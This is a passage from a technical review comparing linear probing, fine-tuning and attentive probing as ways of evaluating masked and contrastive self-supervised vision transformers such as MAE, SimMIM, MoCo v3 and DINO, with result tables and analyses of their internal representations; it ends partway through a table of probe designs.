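The two measures differ most clearly in how they respond to decoder depth. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 decoder blocks, linear accuracy rises from 65.5% to 70.0%, 71.9% and 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy stays at 84.8% or 84.9%. He and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's need to reconstruct pixels, which means its last layers must turn features that describe the scene into detail useful for predicting pixels. A deep decoder can do this itself, but with a one-block decoder the encoder's last blocks take on part of the work, and the linear probe uses their output.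 Fine-tuning can retrain those blocks for recognition, which would leave the fine-tuned score nearly unchanged.

The masking ratio also affects linear accuracy much more than fine-tuned accuracy. Linear accuracy rises from 54.6% at the lowest ratio to 73.5% at a ratio of 75%, while fine-tuned accuracy is roughly level for ratios between 40% and 80%.

Putting mask tokens in the encoder substantially hurts both linear probing and fine-tuning. It lowers linear accuracy by 13.9 points and fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.7. But a ViT-L trained from random weights already reaches 82.5%, and the default MAE improves on that by just 2.4 points, so the 0.7-point loss is more than a quarter of the gain from pretraining. He and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder trains on inputs that are mostly mask tokens and then has to work on whole images that contain none. With the one-block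 decoder, fine-tuning loses only about 4% of the gain from pretraining, so in that case the two scores do disagree.

He and colleagues call the two scores "largely uncorrelated". Over the 19 distinct settings in their ablations, the rank correlation is weak, at about 0.35, but it differs between groups of settings. It is −0.30 among the nine settings that differ only in decoder size, and 0.66 among the default and the ten settings that change the masking, the target or the augmentation. This fits their explanation, because decoder size most directly determines how much reconstruction work the encoder must do. The evidence is thin, though, because many of the fine-tuned scores lie within 0.3 points of each other, and Chen, Xie and He found that repeating a MoCo v3 run often moved its accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

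### MAE against MoCo v3

MoCo v3 drops the queue of stored vectors that earlier versions used and draws its negatives from a batch of 4,096 images. Chen, Xie and He found that training ViTs this way was unstable, with sudden dips in accuracy that were easy to overlook because the final model still looked decent. Keeping the layer that turns patches into vectors frozen at its random starting values made training steadier and raised accuracy.

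The table lists published ImageNet scores. Its MAE models were pretrained for 1,600 epochs on normalised pixels, so they score higher than the ablation models.

| Model | Linear, ViT-B | Linear, ViT-L | Linear, ViT-H | Fine-tuned, ViT-B | Fine-tuned, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| BEiT | – | 52.1 | – | 83.2 | 85.2 |
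| Random weights | – | – | – | 82.3 | 82.6 |

The two protocols differ most for BEiT, whose ViT-L is 25 points behind MoCo v3 under the linear probe and 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. MAE improves relative to MoCo v3 with model size under both protocols. From ViT-B to ViT-L, its linear deficit shrinks from 8.7 points to 1.8, and its fine-tuned lead grows from 0.4 to 1.8.

MAE was pretrained for 1,600 epochs and MoCo v3 for 300, but this difference is a smaller problem for the comparison than it appears. MAE's encoder processes a quarter of each image per epoch, while MoCo v3's processes two crops. Over all of pretraining, that is equivalent to about 400 passes per whole image for MAE and 600 for MoCo v3. On the same hardware, MAE took 31 hours and MoCo v3 took 36. MAE's linear accuracy was still rising at 1,600 epochs.

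The difference in fine-tuning recipes is a bigger worry. Chen, Xie and He obtained the 84.1% for MoCo v3 after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, in a different codebase from MAE's and with much stronger regularisation. They also reported that a ViT-L trained from random weights diverged under that codebase's default settings, so they did not have a mature recipe for a network of this size. Some of MAE's 1.8-point lead may therefore come from the recipe. The recipe is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because MAE also led on COCO, where Li and colleagues searched for settings for each ViT-B separately.

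### Retraining only the last blocks

He et al. also ran partial fine-tuning on the default ViT-L from their ablations. Retraining fewer blocks took more epochs, so they tried 50, 100 and 200 for each number of blocks and kept the best result.

Fine-tuning one block raises MAE's accuracy from 73.5% under the linear probe to 81.0%. Fine-tuning only half of that block gives 79.1%, and fine-tuning four or six blocks gives a score close to that of full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 scores about 4 points higher than MAE under the linear probe but falls behind when one block is fine-tuned. With four blocks, it trails by 2.6 points.

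The half block is the most informative step. It is the block's multilayer perceptron (MLP), two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, which changes each token separately and so cannot move information between patches. The extra 5.6 points therefore come from information that was already in the token the classifier reads but that no weighted sum could recover, like the class in the four-point example. He and colleagues concluded that MAE's features are less linearly separable than MoCo v3's but stronger as non-linear features.

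The half block has about 8.4 million weights, eight times as many as the linear head. A larger trainable part would help almost any backbone, so the gain alone is weak evidence that MAE's features are special. The comparison with MoCo v3 is better evidence, because both models get the same trainable part and MAE scores higher. When four blocks are retrained, the other 20 stay frozen, so MAE's first 20 blocks must give the last four more useful input than MoCo v3's do.

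### The argument over protocols

He et al. concluded from these results that linear probing misses the chance to pursue "strong but non-linear features", which deep networks are good at learning. They added that linear accuracy correlates poorly with transfer to tasks such as detection, and that researchers seldom use it to benchmark pretrained language models.

The argument for linear probing predates MAE. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, chose linear classifiers because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, and this can make up for, and possibly hide, a failure to learn general features during pretraining. Linear classifiers were also more practical, because the study already had to tune 1,782 evaluations (66 models on 27 datasets) and fine-tuning has many more settings to search.

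Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, repeated the first argument in nearly the same words. They pretrained SEER, a convolutional network with up to 10 billion parameters, on a billion unfiltered Instagram images. They acknowledged that fine-tuning gives higher accuracy, but wanted a score that would expose weak features.

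*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero et al., 2023) omits fine-tuning for a related reason, that it alters what the network learned in pretraining. The paper's method predicts how well a model will do, without any labels, from roughly how many independent directions its output vectors occupy. Omitting fine-tuning is reasonable here, because it would change the network that had been measured. To check whether a non-linear head would change the findings, the paper also reports a three-layer MLP probe on a dataset of scenes and a k-NN evaluation on ImageNet, and both gave the same pattern as the linear probe. But all the models were joint-embedding ResNet-50s, so this check doesn't show whether a non-linear head would change the ranking of a masked model.

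### Testing both claims

If fine-tuning can hide failures, some models should look good after fine-tuning on one dataset but be weak on others. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*. They pretrained a ViT-Tiny, with 5.7 million parameters, on ImageNet with both MAE and MoCo v3, then measured the two models' accuracy, in per cent, on datasets of very different sizes.

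| Dataset | Training images | Linear: MAE | Linear: MoCo v3 | Fine-tuned: MAE | Fine-tuned: MoCo v3 | Fine-tuned: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 48.9 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 30.2 |
| Pets | 4,000 | 25.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 26.1 |
| Cars | 8,000 | 8.8 | 44.5 | 78.8 | 83.9 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 31.0 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 42.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 1.4 | 36.2 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
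| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 23.3 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

Someone who looked only at fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy would choose MAE over MoCo v3 and then score 5 to 11 points lower on the four smallest datasets. This supports Goyal and colleagues. But fine-tuning also reveals MAE's weakness when labels are scarce. The weakness doesn't show on ImageNet because its million labelled images are enough to retrain the poor parts of the network.

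The iNaturalist results are evidence against using linear-probe accuracy to choose weights for fine-tuning. MoCo v3 leads by 35 points with a frozen backbone, but after fine-tuning it scores 4.2 points below a network with no pretraining.

Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to different parts of the network by keeping only the first few pretrained blocks, resetting the others to random values and fine-tuning the result. On ImageNet, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early blocks for both methods. On the smaller datasets, each further pretrained block helped, and MoCo v3's later blocks helped more than MAE's. A linear probe uses only the last block's output, so it measures little of the early blocks' value as a starting point.

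Results from a ViT-Tiny may not hold for larger models. MAE's linear deficit on ImageNet is 39 points with the ViT-Tiny but under 2 with a ViT-L, and the later blocks of a ViT-B trained with MAE are much more similar to those of a network trained for recognition. The ImageNet lead is also sensitive to the classifier's input, since MoCo v3 scored 76.8% when the classifier read the average of the patch tokens but 73.7% when it read the usual class token. The original papers don't provide a direct transfer comparison for ViT-L because the models were fine-tuned on different datasets, MoCo v3 on four small ones and MAE on iNaturalist and a large collection of scenes.

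Goyal and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the claim that a linear probe exposes failures. On iNaturalist 2018, a SEER model and a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels both score 47.2% under a linear probe. Fine-tuned, SEER reaches 82.6% and the other network 78.7%, a difference of almost 4 points that did not appear under the linear probe. Across the nine models with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.04, though the mix of convolutional networks and ViTs of very different sizes may lower it. The wildlife-camera dataset in the same comparison can't be used to test the claim, because its linear probes start from weights already fine-tuned on iNaturalist.

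An experiment by Chen, Xie and He is more troubling for the linear probe. They trained a MoCo v3 ViT-B without positional embeddings, so the network could not tell how the image patches were arranged. Its linear accuracy fell only 1.6 points, from 76.5% to 74.9%, and was still about 7 points above that of MAE's ViT-B. They took this to suggest that the normal model makes little use of position. Ignoring position is a serious failure for object detection, but it has little effect on ImageNet linear accuracy.

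Fine-tuning is criticized because it can compensate for flaws in the features, and a trained linear head can do the same to a lesser degree. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) describes a correction that removes leftover positional information from the features of masked models. The correction barely changes linear accuracy, which the paper attributes to the trained head's ability to work around the noise easily. A k-NN classifier can't do this because it has no weights to train.

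Neither side's argument shows which protocol is better in general. Fine-tuning with plenty of labels can hide weak late blocks, and a linear probe can miss strong early ones. Which mistake matters more depends on how many labels the eventual user has and whether they can retrain the backbone.

### Recent papers on masked models

Several newer papers on masked models rely on scores from frozen features. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* states that MAE models cannot reasonably be used without fine-tuning. This is fair for the ViT-Tiny above, which scored 23.3%, but too strong for a ViT-L whose linear accuracy is within two points of MoCo v3's.

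In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested a way to save compute by starting with a shallow network and copying layers into it during training. They evaluated MAE models mainly with k-NN and linear probing, then checked the classification gains with MLP probes and full fine-tuning, and found that the gains can carry over to these evaluations. Scores on frozen features don't always agree. For a ViT-H, copying the middle layers raised linear accuracy from 66.3% to 68.1% but lowered k-NN accuracy from 36.6% to 34.6%.

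*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) compares ways of choosing the mask using a linear probe on frozen features, and reports an advantage of more than 17 points for masks that change during pretraining. The advantage was nearly the same whether or not the probe was trained on augmented images. Its size after fine-tuning is hard to predict. In MAE's ablations, an 8-point drop in linear probing came with a 0.1-point drop in fine-tuning in one case, and a 14-point drop came with a 0.7-point drop in another.

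Linear probing and fine-tuning sometimes agree. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) beats its baselines under both measures on three classification datasets, with every model pretrained for 400 epochs.

Linear probing and fine-tuning can also rank audio models differently. *AudioMosaic* (2026) reports that three models trained on masked sound recordings outperform an audio version of MAE after fine-tuning but do not consistently outperform it under a linear probe. The paper interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning can obscure differences in feature quality. He and colleagues could instead interpret these results as three real improvements that a linear probe does not detect.

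## Why masked models gain more from fine-tuning

On ImageNet, a fine-tuned MAE ViT-B scores 15.6 points higher than the same model under a linear probe, while the difference for MoCo v3 is 6.5 points. He et al. suggested that MAE's last blocks do some of the pixel reconstruction, which makes their output less suitable for a linear classifier, and that fine-tuning can correct this. Several groups have since examined the internals of both kinds of network, but much of their evidence is correlational because it compares trained networks that differ in many ways at once. A few experiments alter a network and measure which scores change, which gives stronger evidence about causes.

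### Attention in contrastive and masked models

Each block of a ViT-B has 12 attention heads, which are unrelated to the task heads that researchers train on a backbone. The attention heads run in parallel, and each computes its own set of attention weights, in which each token's weights over the image's tokens add up to 1.

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares two ViT-B models, one pretrained with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM. It measures attention distance, the average distance from a token's own patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In the later blocks, this distance is much larger for MoCo v3, whose tokens gather information from across the image, than for SimMIM, whose tokens gather it mostly from nearby patches.

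A second measure captures whether different tokens attend to different places. Let q be a token chosen uniformly at random, and let k be a token chosen with probability equal to q's attention weight on it. The normalised mutual information is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where I(q, k) is how much knowing q tells us about k, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about one of them alone. If every token has the same attention map, q tells us nothing about k and the score is 0. If each token attends only to itself, the score is 1. In the later blocks MoCo v3 scores far lower than SimMIM. Its attention maps for two distant patches show almost the same object outline.

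When all tokens share one attention map, the attention layer adds the same vector to each of them, so the tokens of an image move together. Park and colleagues observed this in MoCo v3, where attention pushes different images apart but barely spreads the tokens within an image. This suits a linear classifier, which only needs to tell images apart. In SimMIM, attention moves each token differently. They also found the MoCo v3 pattern in DINO and the SimMIM pattern in MAE and BEiT.

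The features of MoCo v3 and SimMIM also differ in spatial frequency. A Fourier transform over the 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens separates slow changes across the grid from rapid ones, and the rapid changes are much weaker in MoCo v3. This fits the results of linear probes on Stylized ImageNet, a dataset that replaces the original textures of images with others. The MoCo v3 probe relies more on shape, even more than a model trained with labels, while the SimMIM probe relies more on texture. Fine-tuning narrows these differences but does not remove them.

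*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the attention heads within a block differ from one another. In MoCo v3 and in a supervised ViT-B, the differences almost disappear in the last three blocks. In SimMIM they persist in every block, and some heads attend locally while others attend broadly. The short average attention distance that Park and colleagues measured does not show this variation.

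These measurements show that contrastive models have uniform attention in their late layers and high linear accuracy, and that masked models have varied attention and high fine-tuned accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't show that the attention patterns cause the accuracy.

### Tasks that depend on location

Xie and colleagues also compared masked with supervised pretraining on several kinds of task, including some that depend on exact positions. They fine-tuned SwinV2-B, a transformer that computes attention within windows, after three kinds of pretraining. ImageNet-22K is a larger labelled dataset with about 22,000 classes.

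| Task | Measure | Labels, ImageNet-1K | Labels, ImageNet-22K | Masked, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pose, COCO | AP | 75.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Human pose, CrowdPose | AP | 70.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| Depth, NYUv2 | error, lower is better | 0.352 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| Depth, KITTI | error, lower is better | 2.313 | 2.240 | 2.050 |
| Object tracking, LaSOT | success score | 69.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

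The masked model leads by a wide margin on pose and depth and by a narrow one on tracking. In classification, it leads on iNaturalist 2018 (79.6% against 77.7% for the model trained on ImageNet-1K labels) but trails by 3.6 points on average across seven general datasets, including some whose classes ImageNet already covers. The table has no contrastive model, so it supports a claim only about masked versus supervised pretraining. The comparison also can't show that varied, partly local attention causes the gains, because the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

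To test whether uniform late attention does harm, Xie and colleagues removed layers from the end of the supervised network before fine-tuning it. With two to eight layers removed, pose estimation improved over the full network and depth estimation stayed about the same. The masked model did not benefit from removing layers. This is causal evidence that the supervised model's last layers hold back pose estimation. It doesn't show that uniform attention is the reason, because removing a layer also removes everything else in it.

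### Early blocks and late blocks

Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every block. SimMIM's accuracy is higher than MoCo v3's in the early blocks and lower in the late ones. MoCo v3's accuracy rises steadily with depth, while SimMIM's peaks and then falls over the last few blocks. Even SimMIM's best block is less accurate than MoCo v3's best. Since SimMIM has only a very small prediction head, Park and colleagues inferred that its last blocks act as a decoder. They expected MAE's separate decoder to do this work instead.

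MAE's decoder takes over only part of the reconstruction from a large encoder. Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2025), in *MIM-Refiner*, pointed out that the decoder stays small as the encoder grows, so the encoder holds 77% of all parameters with a ViT-B and 96% with a ViT-H. They measured k-NN accuracy after every block and found that in the larger models it peaks in the middle of the encoder and then falls, more steeply the larger the model. In the ViT-H, the middle blocks raise k-NN accuracy sharply but hardly affect reconstruction, while the late blocks reduce the reconstruction loss quickly and lower k-NN accuracy.

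This supports He and colleagues' account more directly than the decoder ablations did, because the two effects occur in the same blocks. It is still a correlation across blocks, and a bigger decoder may not be enough to prevent the decline, since CrossMAE, a variant with a deeper decoder, shows it too.

Park and colleagues also tested how much the early and late blocks matter for fine-tuning by resetting some blocks to random values and then fine-tuning the whole network. SimMIM lost more accuracy than MoCo v3 when early blocks were reset, and less when late blocks were reset. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ViT-Tiny. Because resetting is an intervention, this is evidence that SimMIM's fine-tuned accuracy depends on its early blocks, but the evidence is modest. Park and colleagues ran each setting once, used the same fine-tuning settings for both models, and found only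 a marginal difference at one of the depths.

### How fine-tuning changes the features

In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) compared the features of MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO, using a ViT-B for each. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between images in one network's features match those in another's. Subtracting one network's feature vectors from the other's would mean little, because corresponding features may be in different positions.

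Take m images and put one layer's features for them in the rows of a matrix X, and another layer's features in the rows of Y. The matrix K = XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of images in the first layer, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both matrices, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products, up to a constant factor. CKA is near 1 when both layers place the same pairs of images close together, because the large entries of the two matrices are then in the same positions, and near 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. Rotating the features leaves XXᵀ unchanged, and X and Y can have different widths, so CKA can compare a ViT with a convolutional network. Shekhar and colleagues estimated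 CKA from 1,024 images in batches of 32.

MoCo v3 and DINO have very similar features until the last three blocks, while MAE's features differ from both from early on. The first quarter of MAE's layers resembles the first half of the other two networks, and the rest of MAE resembles their second half. Within each block, the attention and normalisation layers differ most and the fully connected layers least. k-NN accuracy in MAE and MoCo v3 begins to diverge after the third block. Two networks with different architectures but the same type of objective also resemble each other more than two ViTs with different types of objective, at least when the compared layers are far apart.

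Xie and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers within each network. SimMIM's layers are all alike, with values between 0.9 and 1.0, while a supervised model's range from 0.5 to 1.0. MoCo v3 resembles SimMIM on this measure, although its attention resembles the supervised model's. Masked and contrastive models therefore don't differ on every measure.

Shekhar and colleagues trained linear probes on the class tokens of several blocks together to find out where the class information is. The table shows ImageNet accuracy.

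| Class tokens used | MAE | MoCo v3 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block only | 67.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Last block and the best other block | 69.5 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| All blocks | 70.1 | 75.8 | 77.2 |

Probing the earlier blocks along with the last one gains MAE 2.4 points, while the other two models lose about half a point. Shekhar and colleagues concluded that MAE spreads class information over its depth. That is a fair conclusion, but the spread accounts for little of MAE's deficit to MoCo v3, which is 8.6 points with the last block alone and 5.7 with all the blocks. A three-layer non-linear probe on the last class token added only 1.3 points.

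Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels makes MAE's features closely resemble those of a MoCo v3 model that has not been fine-tuned. The attention and normalisation layers, which differed most, become the most alike. Probing the earlier blocks as well as the last no longer helps, so the class information is now available in the last block. Fine-tuning also discards some information that ImageNet labels rarely depend on, such as the direction an object faces. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct a picture from its class token. Given MAE's token, the generator preserved the object's direction, but given the token of MoCo v3, DINO or a fine-tuned MAE, it produced objects facing either way.

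The two versions of MAE differ only in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must cause these changes. It is less clear whether the changes also produce the gain in accuracy. Any network that learns ImageNet labels has to group images by class, and MoCo v3 already does so to a large extent, so some convergence with MoCo v3 would happen from any starting point. A network trained on labels from random weights would have been a useful control.

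The fine-tuning recipe also affects where the changes occur. Park and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, SimMIM's late attention becomes much more uniform, while most other differences from MoCo v3 shrink but persist. Like He and colleagues, they used lower learning rates for earlier blocks. They multiplied the rate by 0.65 at each block going back from the head, so the first block of a ViT-B trained at under 1% of the head's rate, and the early blocks couldn't change much.

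Shekhar and colleagues also claimed that MAE's attention weights follow a straighter path during fine-tuning. They say that a score of 1 means a perfectly straight path, yet they interpret MAE's lower score as a sign of a straighter path, so this result is hard to use.

They trained a Mask R-CNN on COCO with each backbone first frozen and then fine-tuned, and the detection results show what frozen features lack.

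| Backbone | AP, frozen | AP, fine-tuned | Small objects, frozen | Large objects, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 51.6 | 18.7 | 39.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 48.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 |
| DINO | 32.6 | 47.7 | 19.9 | 44.1 |

Frozen MAE beats MoCo v3 on small objects and roughly ties with it on large ones, which fits the idea that MAE's tokens hold local detail but lack information about the whole object. After fine-tuning, MAE also leads on large objects, by 1.5 points. DINO complicates this account because it is a joint-embedding model but has the best frozen score on small objects. Shekhar and colleagues attributed this to DINO's training on small crops as well as large ones. When DINO was pretrained without the small crops, its overall score fell to 30.0, just below MAE's.

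### Changing attention and the objective

Park and colleagues restricted attention in MoCo v3 to a square window around each patch, 27, 21 or 15 patches wide. On a 14 by 14 grid, the widest window covers every patch, so only the two smaller ones limit attention. As the window shrank, linear probing accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose.

This is the most direct evidence that attention range affects the two scores in opposite directions. But it comes from one contrastive model, so it can't show how much of the difference between MoCo v3 and a masked model comes from attention range.

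They also trained a ViT-B on both objectives at once, with the loss (1 − λ)L_masked + λL_contrastive. On ImageNet, the mixtures beat both pure objectives under a linear probe and after fine-tuning. With λ = 0.2, the early blocks behaved like SimMIM's and the late blocks like MoCo v3's, and the model reached 68.8% on iNaturalist 2018, compared with 66.2% for MoCo v3 and 62.1% for SimMIM. The experiment shows that the choice of objective causes the difference in scores, but it can't isolate which resulting change is responsible, because attention, frequency content and other properties all change together.

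One result in the same comparison goes against the explanation that uniform tokens make contrastive models unsuitable for dense tasks. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, the contrastive model MoCo v3 scored 39.7 in mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes), while the masked model SimMIM scored 35.4.

### Repairing the late blocks

If the late blocks lower a masked model's linear accuracy, retraining them without labels should raise it. Alkin and colleagues took trained masked models and attached a contrastive projection head to each block in the last third of the encoder. They then trained for 20 or 30 epochs on ImageNet images. The loss pulls an image's features towards the most similar features in a queue of recent images and pushes them away from those of the rest of the batch. Here are the results for MAE's ViT-L, in per cent except for the last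 row.

| Test | MAE | After refinement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 60.6 | 81.5 | +20.9 |
| Linear probing | 77.5 | 82.8 | +5.3 |
| One labelled image per class | 14.3 | 57.8 | +43.5 |
| 1% of labels | 67.7 | 76.1 | +8.4 |
| 10% of labels | 79.3 | 81.2 | +1.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 85.7 | 85.6 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned detection, COCO AP | 55.2 | 54.9 | −0.3 |

The benefit shrinks as the number of labels grows and is gone once fine-tuning has all of them. Larger models behave similarly. Refinement raised the ViT-H's linear accuracy from 78.2% to 83.7% and its fine-tuned accuracy from 86.7% to 86.9%. (The probe here may use the last four blocks, so the MAE scores are higher than those in the original paper.)

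This intervention shows that the late blocks limit a masked model's frozen scores. The early blocks hardly need to change during the refinement, since freezing the first half of a ViT-L throughout lowered k-NN accuracy by only 0.4 points. That test used data2vec 2.0, a masked model that predicts features instead of pixels. The fine-tuned score is consistent with this explanation, because fine-tuning with all the labels can repair the late blocks by itself, and repairing them beforehand adds nothing.

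The experiment is weaker evidence that reconstruction made the late blocks bad, because contrastive training tends to raise k-NN accuracy whatever the blocks did before. With data2vec 2.0's ViT-L, a single contrastive head on the last block raised k-NN accuracy from 51.8% to 80.2%, and attaching heads to the last eight blocks added only another 0.8 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on training the better middle blocks directly. Alkin and colleagues also tried deleting the last few blocks, or resetting them so that the middle blocks' output would pass straight through, and had little success with either.

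### Removing positional noise

Masked models also have to track each patch's location, because they need it to predict hidden patches. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) treats the location information left in the representations as noise and removes it. The method first finds the principal components of a model's patch tokens, which are the directions along which the tokens vary most. In masked models, some of the strongest components separate the left of the image from the right, or the top from the bottom.

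To identify such components automatically, the method compares real photographs with synthetic noise images that contain no objects. For a given component and patch position, let P be the share of photographs in which the patch scores above zero on that component, and Q the share of noise images. The score for that position is

$$\frac{2\,[PQ + (1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2 + (1-P)^2} + \sqrt{Q^2 + (1-Q)^2}}$$

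and the component's score is the average over positions. If P and Q are both 1, the component responds identically whether or not the image has any content, and the score is 1. If both are 0.5, the score is about 0.71, because a coin toss would give the same result. Every model trained with masking, including iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, has at least two components above 0.75. DINO and a supervised ViT have none. The correction subtracts the components above that threshold and needs no training.

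With MAE's ViT-B, the correction improves a k-NN classifier that combines votes from individual patches, raising its accuracy from 59.3% to 60.6% on ImageNet and from 16.4% to 19.1% on iNaturalist. The reported gains in outlining the main object in a picture without training are larger but harder to interpret. For CAPI, a masked model, the overlap with the true outline rose from 66.1% to 78.1%, but the corrected version also uses a new rule for choosing the foreground region. With the original rule, the correction raised the overlap to 68.0%. For MAE, the correction alone lowered the overlap slightly, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

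With a trained head, the correction raised MAE's linear accuracy only from 50.60% to 50.63%, the mean IoU of a linear segmentation head from 20.43 to 20.52, and attentive probing by 0.1 points. The correction should help a linear probe very little, because it multiplies each feature vector z by a fixed matrix A. The probe then computes W(Az) + b, which equals (WA)z + b, so a probe on the uncorrected features can compute the same function with weights WA. Removing directions therefore can't lower a linear probe's best achievable training loss.

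This intervention rules out positional noise as the reason MAE's linear accuracy is lower than MoCo v3's. The noise lowers MAE's k-NN accuracy somewhat, but a linear probe can already ignore it.

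## Attentive probing of models that spread information across patches

A linear probe can learn to ignore unwanted directions in a feature vector, such as MAE's positional noise, but it can't select which patches contribute to that vector. Attentive probing, introduced in the first section, lets the head select them, and this matters most for masked models.

### Attention from the class token

A class token receives information about the image only through attention, so its attention weights show where that information comes from. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured these weights in ViTs pretrained with MAE, DINO, MoCo v3 and iBOT. They rescaled the class token's weights over the 196 patches so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy

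$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{196} p_j \ln p_j$$

where pⱼ is the weight on patch j. The entropy is 0 if all the weight falls on one patch, and ln 196, about 5.28, if every patch gets the same weight. In MAE it stays close to the maximum through all the blocks, while in the joint-embedding models it falls in the deeper ones. Averaged over the blocks of a ViT-B, it is 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO. An even spread over about 153 patches would give the first value, and one over about 110 patches the second, so DINO is more selective than MAE but still draws on much of the image.

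MAE's class token also gives 40 to 50% of its attention to itself, which leaves less for the patches. This probably matters less than the even spread of its attention across the patches. Fine-tuning MAE on ImageNet labels lowers the entropy to the level of the joint-embedding models but increases the token's attention to itself, and the fine-tuned model classifies well.

To test whether the patch tokens contain information that the class token misses, the team trained a linear classifier on three summaries of the same frozen tokens. The "learned weights" summary is the one-query pooling from the first section. CAPI has no class token. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

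| Backbone | Average of patches | Class token | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE ViT-L | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| SimMIM ViT-B | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| CAPI ViT-L | 76.2 | – | 82.4 |
| DINO ViT-B | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

DINO and MoCo v3 gain nothing from the learned weights, so the extra parameters don't raise accuracy by themselves. The masked models gain much more on smaller datasets. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, learned weights raise the accuracy of MAE's ViT-B from 45.8% to 65.9% and SimMIM's from 17.9% to 61.8%.

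The team also pooled MAE's patch tokens with attention weights taken from DINO. A linear classifier on the pooled tokens reached 70.9%, close to the 71.6% with learned weights. Because ImageNet labels did not influence the DINO weights, this is good evidence that MAE's patch tokens hold class information that its class token does not capture. But pooling with one set of weights closes only part of the gap, leaving MAE's ViT-B 3.5 points behind MoCo v3.

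### Several queries

With one query, every feature of the summary uses the same mixture of patches. A bird's beak and its wing may both identify the species, and a probe can do better if it pools them separately. Let X be the matrix whose N columns are the patch tokens, each with D numbers. The probe learns M query vectors u₁ to u_M, also with D numbers each, and a matrix W_V, and computes

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad V = W_V X, \qquad y_j = V_j\, a_j$$

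The softmax turns the N dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe splits the D_o rows of V into M equal slices, V₁ to V_M, and query j pools only V_j to produce y_j. Concatenating y₁ to y_M gives a vector y of D_o numbers, which is the input to a linear classifier Wy + b. For a ViT-B with 12 queries and D_o = 768, each query contributes 64 numbers.

This is the "efficient probe" that *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* introduced. It simplifies an older design, multi-head cross-attention, in which each head has a short query qⱼ of D/M numbers and a key projection W_{K,j} that shrinks the tokens to the same length. The older design computes its weights from

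$$(W_{K,j}X)^\top q_j = X^\top (W_{K,j}^\top q_j) = X^\top u_j$$

The key projection and the short query therefore affect the result only through their product, a single vector of D numbers. Training that vector directly gives the same range of possible weights. For 12 heads on a ViT-B, this replaces 590,592 parameters with 9,216, and accuracy on MAE is 75.1% either way. Deleting the key projection but keeping the short queries lowers accuracy to 72.9%, because each query then uses only 64 of the 768 features.

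W_V also matters when there are several queries, because it lets each one draw its 64 numbers from all the features. Without it, accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.1%. More puzzlingly, W_V also helps a plain average, raising accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. W and W_V multiply into a single matrix, so the classifier is still linear in the average and can't compute anything new. The 1.3 points must come from how training proceeds, and differences of that size between probes should be interpreted with some caution.

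### Designs and their sizes

Most published attentive probes use one learned query with several heads and differ in which extra matrices they train. The parameter counts below are for a ViT-B and 1,000 classes, and include the classifier's 769,000. The CAE and V-JEPA counts are estimates from the dimensions of their matrices.

| Probe | Trained besides the classifier | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
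| One query | a single vector | 0.77 million |
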